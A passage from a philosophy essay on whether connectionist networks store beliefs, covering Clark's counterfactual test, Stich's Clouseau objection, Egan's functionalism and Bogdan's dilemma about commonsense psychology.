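Ramsey was more willing to concede another claim in the 1990 argument, that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a scientist could generalise about. He was inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel's criticism of this claim and offered a revised version. *Beyond Eliminativism* argues for a more relaxed view, on which a good high-level description can group mechanisms that are physically very different. Beliefs might usefully group mechanisms in this way even if they match no discrete states in an individual's processing. On this view, it doesn't matter much that Networks A and B have such different weights, because "believes that dogs have fur" could still be the best way to describe what they share.

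### Taking a belief away to see what it did

Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which beliefs caused an action without finding a separate state in the network for each belief. On his proposal, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. If someone sees a car crash and dials 999, her belief that there was a crash is a cause of the call because she wouldn't have dialled without it. She would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur, so that belief is not a cause. Clark thought that something must also grasp the concepts involved and have a conscious mental life to be a believer.

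Stich objected in *Do True Believers Exist?* that the test fails when someone has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose either of Clouseau's beliefs would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying, and that if he lacked one, the other would come to mind. The table shows whether he would still reach the conclusion.

| What he actually relied on | Without the train belief | Without the hotel belief | Without either |
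|---|---|---|---|
| The train belief | Yes | Yes | No |
| The hotel belief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No |

The rows are identical, so taking beliefs away can't show which one he used. Clark's test also gives the wrong result in every row, because it implies that neither belief was a cause. Stich points out that the case is ordinary, since people often have several reasons for the same conclusion.

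Clark's test makes interference somewhat relevant to causal roles. To find out what the woman would have done without her belief about cats, we have to suppose that she lacks that belief and is otherwise the same. In a network where removing one fact wrecks many others, removing the fact about cats might also stop the network from dialling 999, and we would wrongly count that fact as a cause. If researchers could change one fact without disturbing the others, they could use the test on a network in ordinary cases, but they would still get three identical rows for Clouseau.

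Researchers would do better to intervene during the inference, leaving both standing beliefs in place and blocking only what the hotel belief was contributing at that moment, with the rest of the processing unchanged. If Clouseau had relied on the train belief, blocking the hotel belief's contribution would not change his conclusion. Such interventions are much harder in people, but causal tracing, which restores one internal state at a time, shows that they are practical in networks. Tracing picks out layers and positions in a sentence rather than beliefs, so it could settle the question about Clouseau only if the hotel belief made a contribution that researchers could isolate.

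By the time of this exchange, Stich had begun to doubt that such disputes could establish eliminativism. Even if people are wrong about what beliefs are like, concluding that there are none requires a further view about what the word "belief" refers to. If it refers only to things that fit nearly everything people say about beliefs, a few mistakes would be enough to eliminate beliefs, but the same standard would eliminate most of what any current theory describes. If it refers to whatever real kind of state people have been talking about, however poorly they understand it, as the philosopher William Lycan thought, then almost nothing could eliminate beliefs, and we might have to say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen.

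The 1990 paper expressed hope for a theory somewhere between these. Stich later thought that no theory of reference was correct for such cases, and that eliminativism was very likely neither true nor false. If he is right, then even if we grant all its claims about people and networks, the argument from interference would show only that a network's stored facts differ from beliefs in one respect. It would leave open whether that difference means they are not beliefs.

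### Does talk of beliefs imply anything about storage?

Egan grants that people treat beliefs as discrete inner causes, but denies that this commits them to any view of how the mind stores beliefs. People rely on generalisations, such as that someone who wants something and believes that only one action will bring it about will, other things being equal, take that action. Such generalisations describe what beliefs do without specifying what they are made of. Egan mentions Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit among the philosophers who have defended similar positions. The general idea is functionalist, meaning that a state counts as a belief because of its typical causes and effects, whatever underlies it.

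Egan supports this with evidence about children, who have the concepts of belief and desire by age six or seven. Nothing suggests that they have opinions about whether the causes of behaviour are separate structures in the head. Adults largely agree about what other people believe, but they have very different ideas, or none, about what a belief is. Their explanations of behaviour would be unaffected if beliefs turned out to consist of some mysterious soul-stuff.

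This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can depend on something they have never thought about. A child who counts sweets may have no opinion on whether sweets are discrete objects, but counting them works only because they are. Similarly, talking about gaining one belief and losing another might work only if beliefs are stored separately.

Egan's better argument is that something can be discrete at one level of description without being discrete at a lower one. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics although its chemical structure may have no special place in biochemistry. The example is not ideal, because biochemists traced the disease to one changed amino acid in the 1950s and the gene occupies a definite stretch of DNA. The gene is therefore closer to a record with its own address than to a fact in Network A.

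Two sounds can change independently and have separate effects without occupying separate places. When a flute and a violin play different notes together, the air pressure at any point is a single number that depends on both instruments, and no part of the air carries only the flute's sound. Yet the flute can stop while the violin continues, and a string tuned to the flute's note will vibrate in response to the flute and hardly at all to the violin. This works because sound waves add up, as the components did in the network with keys at right angles.

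In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents the eliminativist with a dilemma. If common sense requires only that some mechanism makes it true that people have discrete beliefs, the requirement is too weak for connectionism to refute. If it requires the mechanism itself to have discrete parts that match beliefs, connectionism might refute it, but there is no good evidence that common sense requires this. Introspection certainly provides none. Bogdan reports that his own spontaneous thinking is mostly a loose flow of half-formed ideas, and jokes that if this were evidence of how the mind is built, it would strongly favor connectionism.

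The dilemma is effective against the demand for separate storage, but the Clouseau example fits neither of its two options. The example doesn't require symbols or a place in the head for the belief about the hotel, but it does rule out some mechanisms. If Clouseau used everything he had stored equally every time he drew a conclusion, he could never rely on his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel, however sensible his conclusions were.

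Egan can't dismiss this requirement, because she agrees that the causes of behaviour matter. She imagines a robot that behaves just like a person because Martian scientists are moving its limbs and speech organs by remote control. She thinks it may well have no beliefs, since its own inner states don't cause its behaviour. If causes matter in the robot's case, they should also matter when we ask which of Clouseau's beliefs led him to suspect the butler.

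Dispositional accounts of belief require the least of how beliefs are stored, but they have the most trouble explaining the Clouseau case. Clouseau has the same general dispositions about the hotel and the train whichever belief he relied on. A dispositionalist could look for finer differences, such as how he would react if a colleague told him that the train was running after all. If he had relied on his belief about the train, he might hesitate before remembering the hotel, but if he had relied on his belief about the hotel, he would carry on as before. This test will often work, though not if the second reason comes to mind so quickly that he never hesitates.

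A more drastic response is to deny that beliefs cause anything, and say that we mention them only to show why an action made sense. The question about Clouseau would then not be about causes. Egan objects that in ordinary speech, "because" seems to work the same way in "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" as in "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded."

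It is less clear how often such questions must have an answer. If someone asks Alice whether she went to the office for the e-mail or for her research assistant, she may say "both" or that she has no idea, and perhaps there is nothing more to find out. Nobody would conclude from this that she had no desires. But if such questions never had an answer for anyone, it would never be true that a woman quit smoking because of what she believed about her health rather than because of everything she believed. That would be a much bigger change to how people explain one another's actions, and a network could require it even if the network gained and lost facts one at a time.
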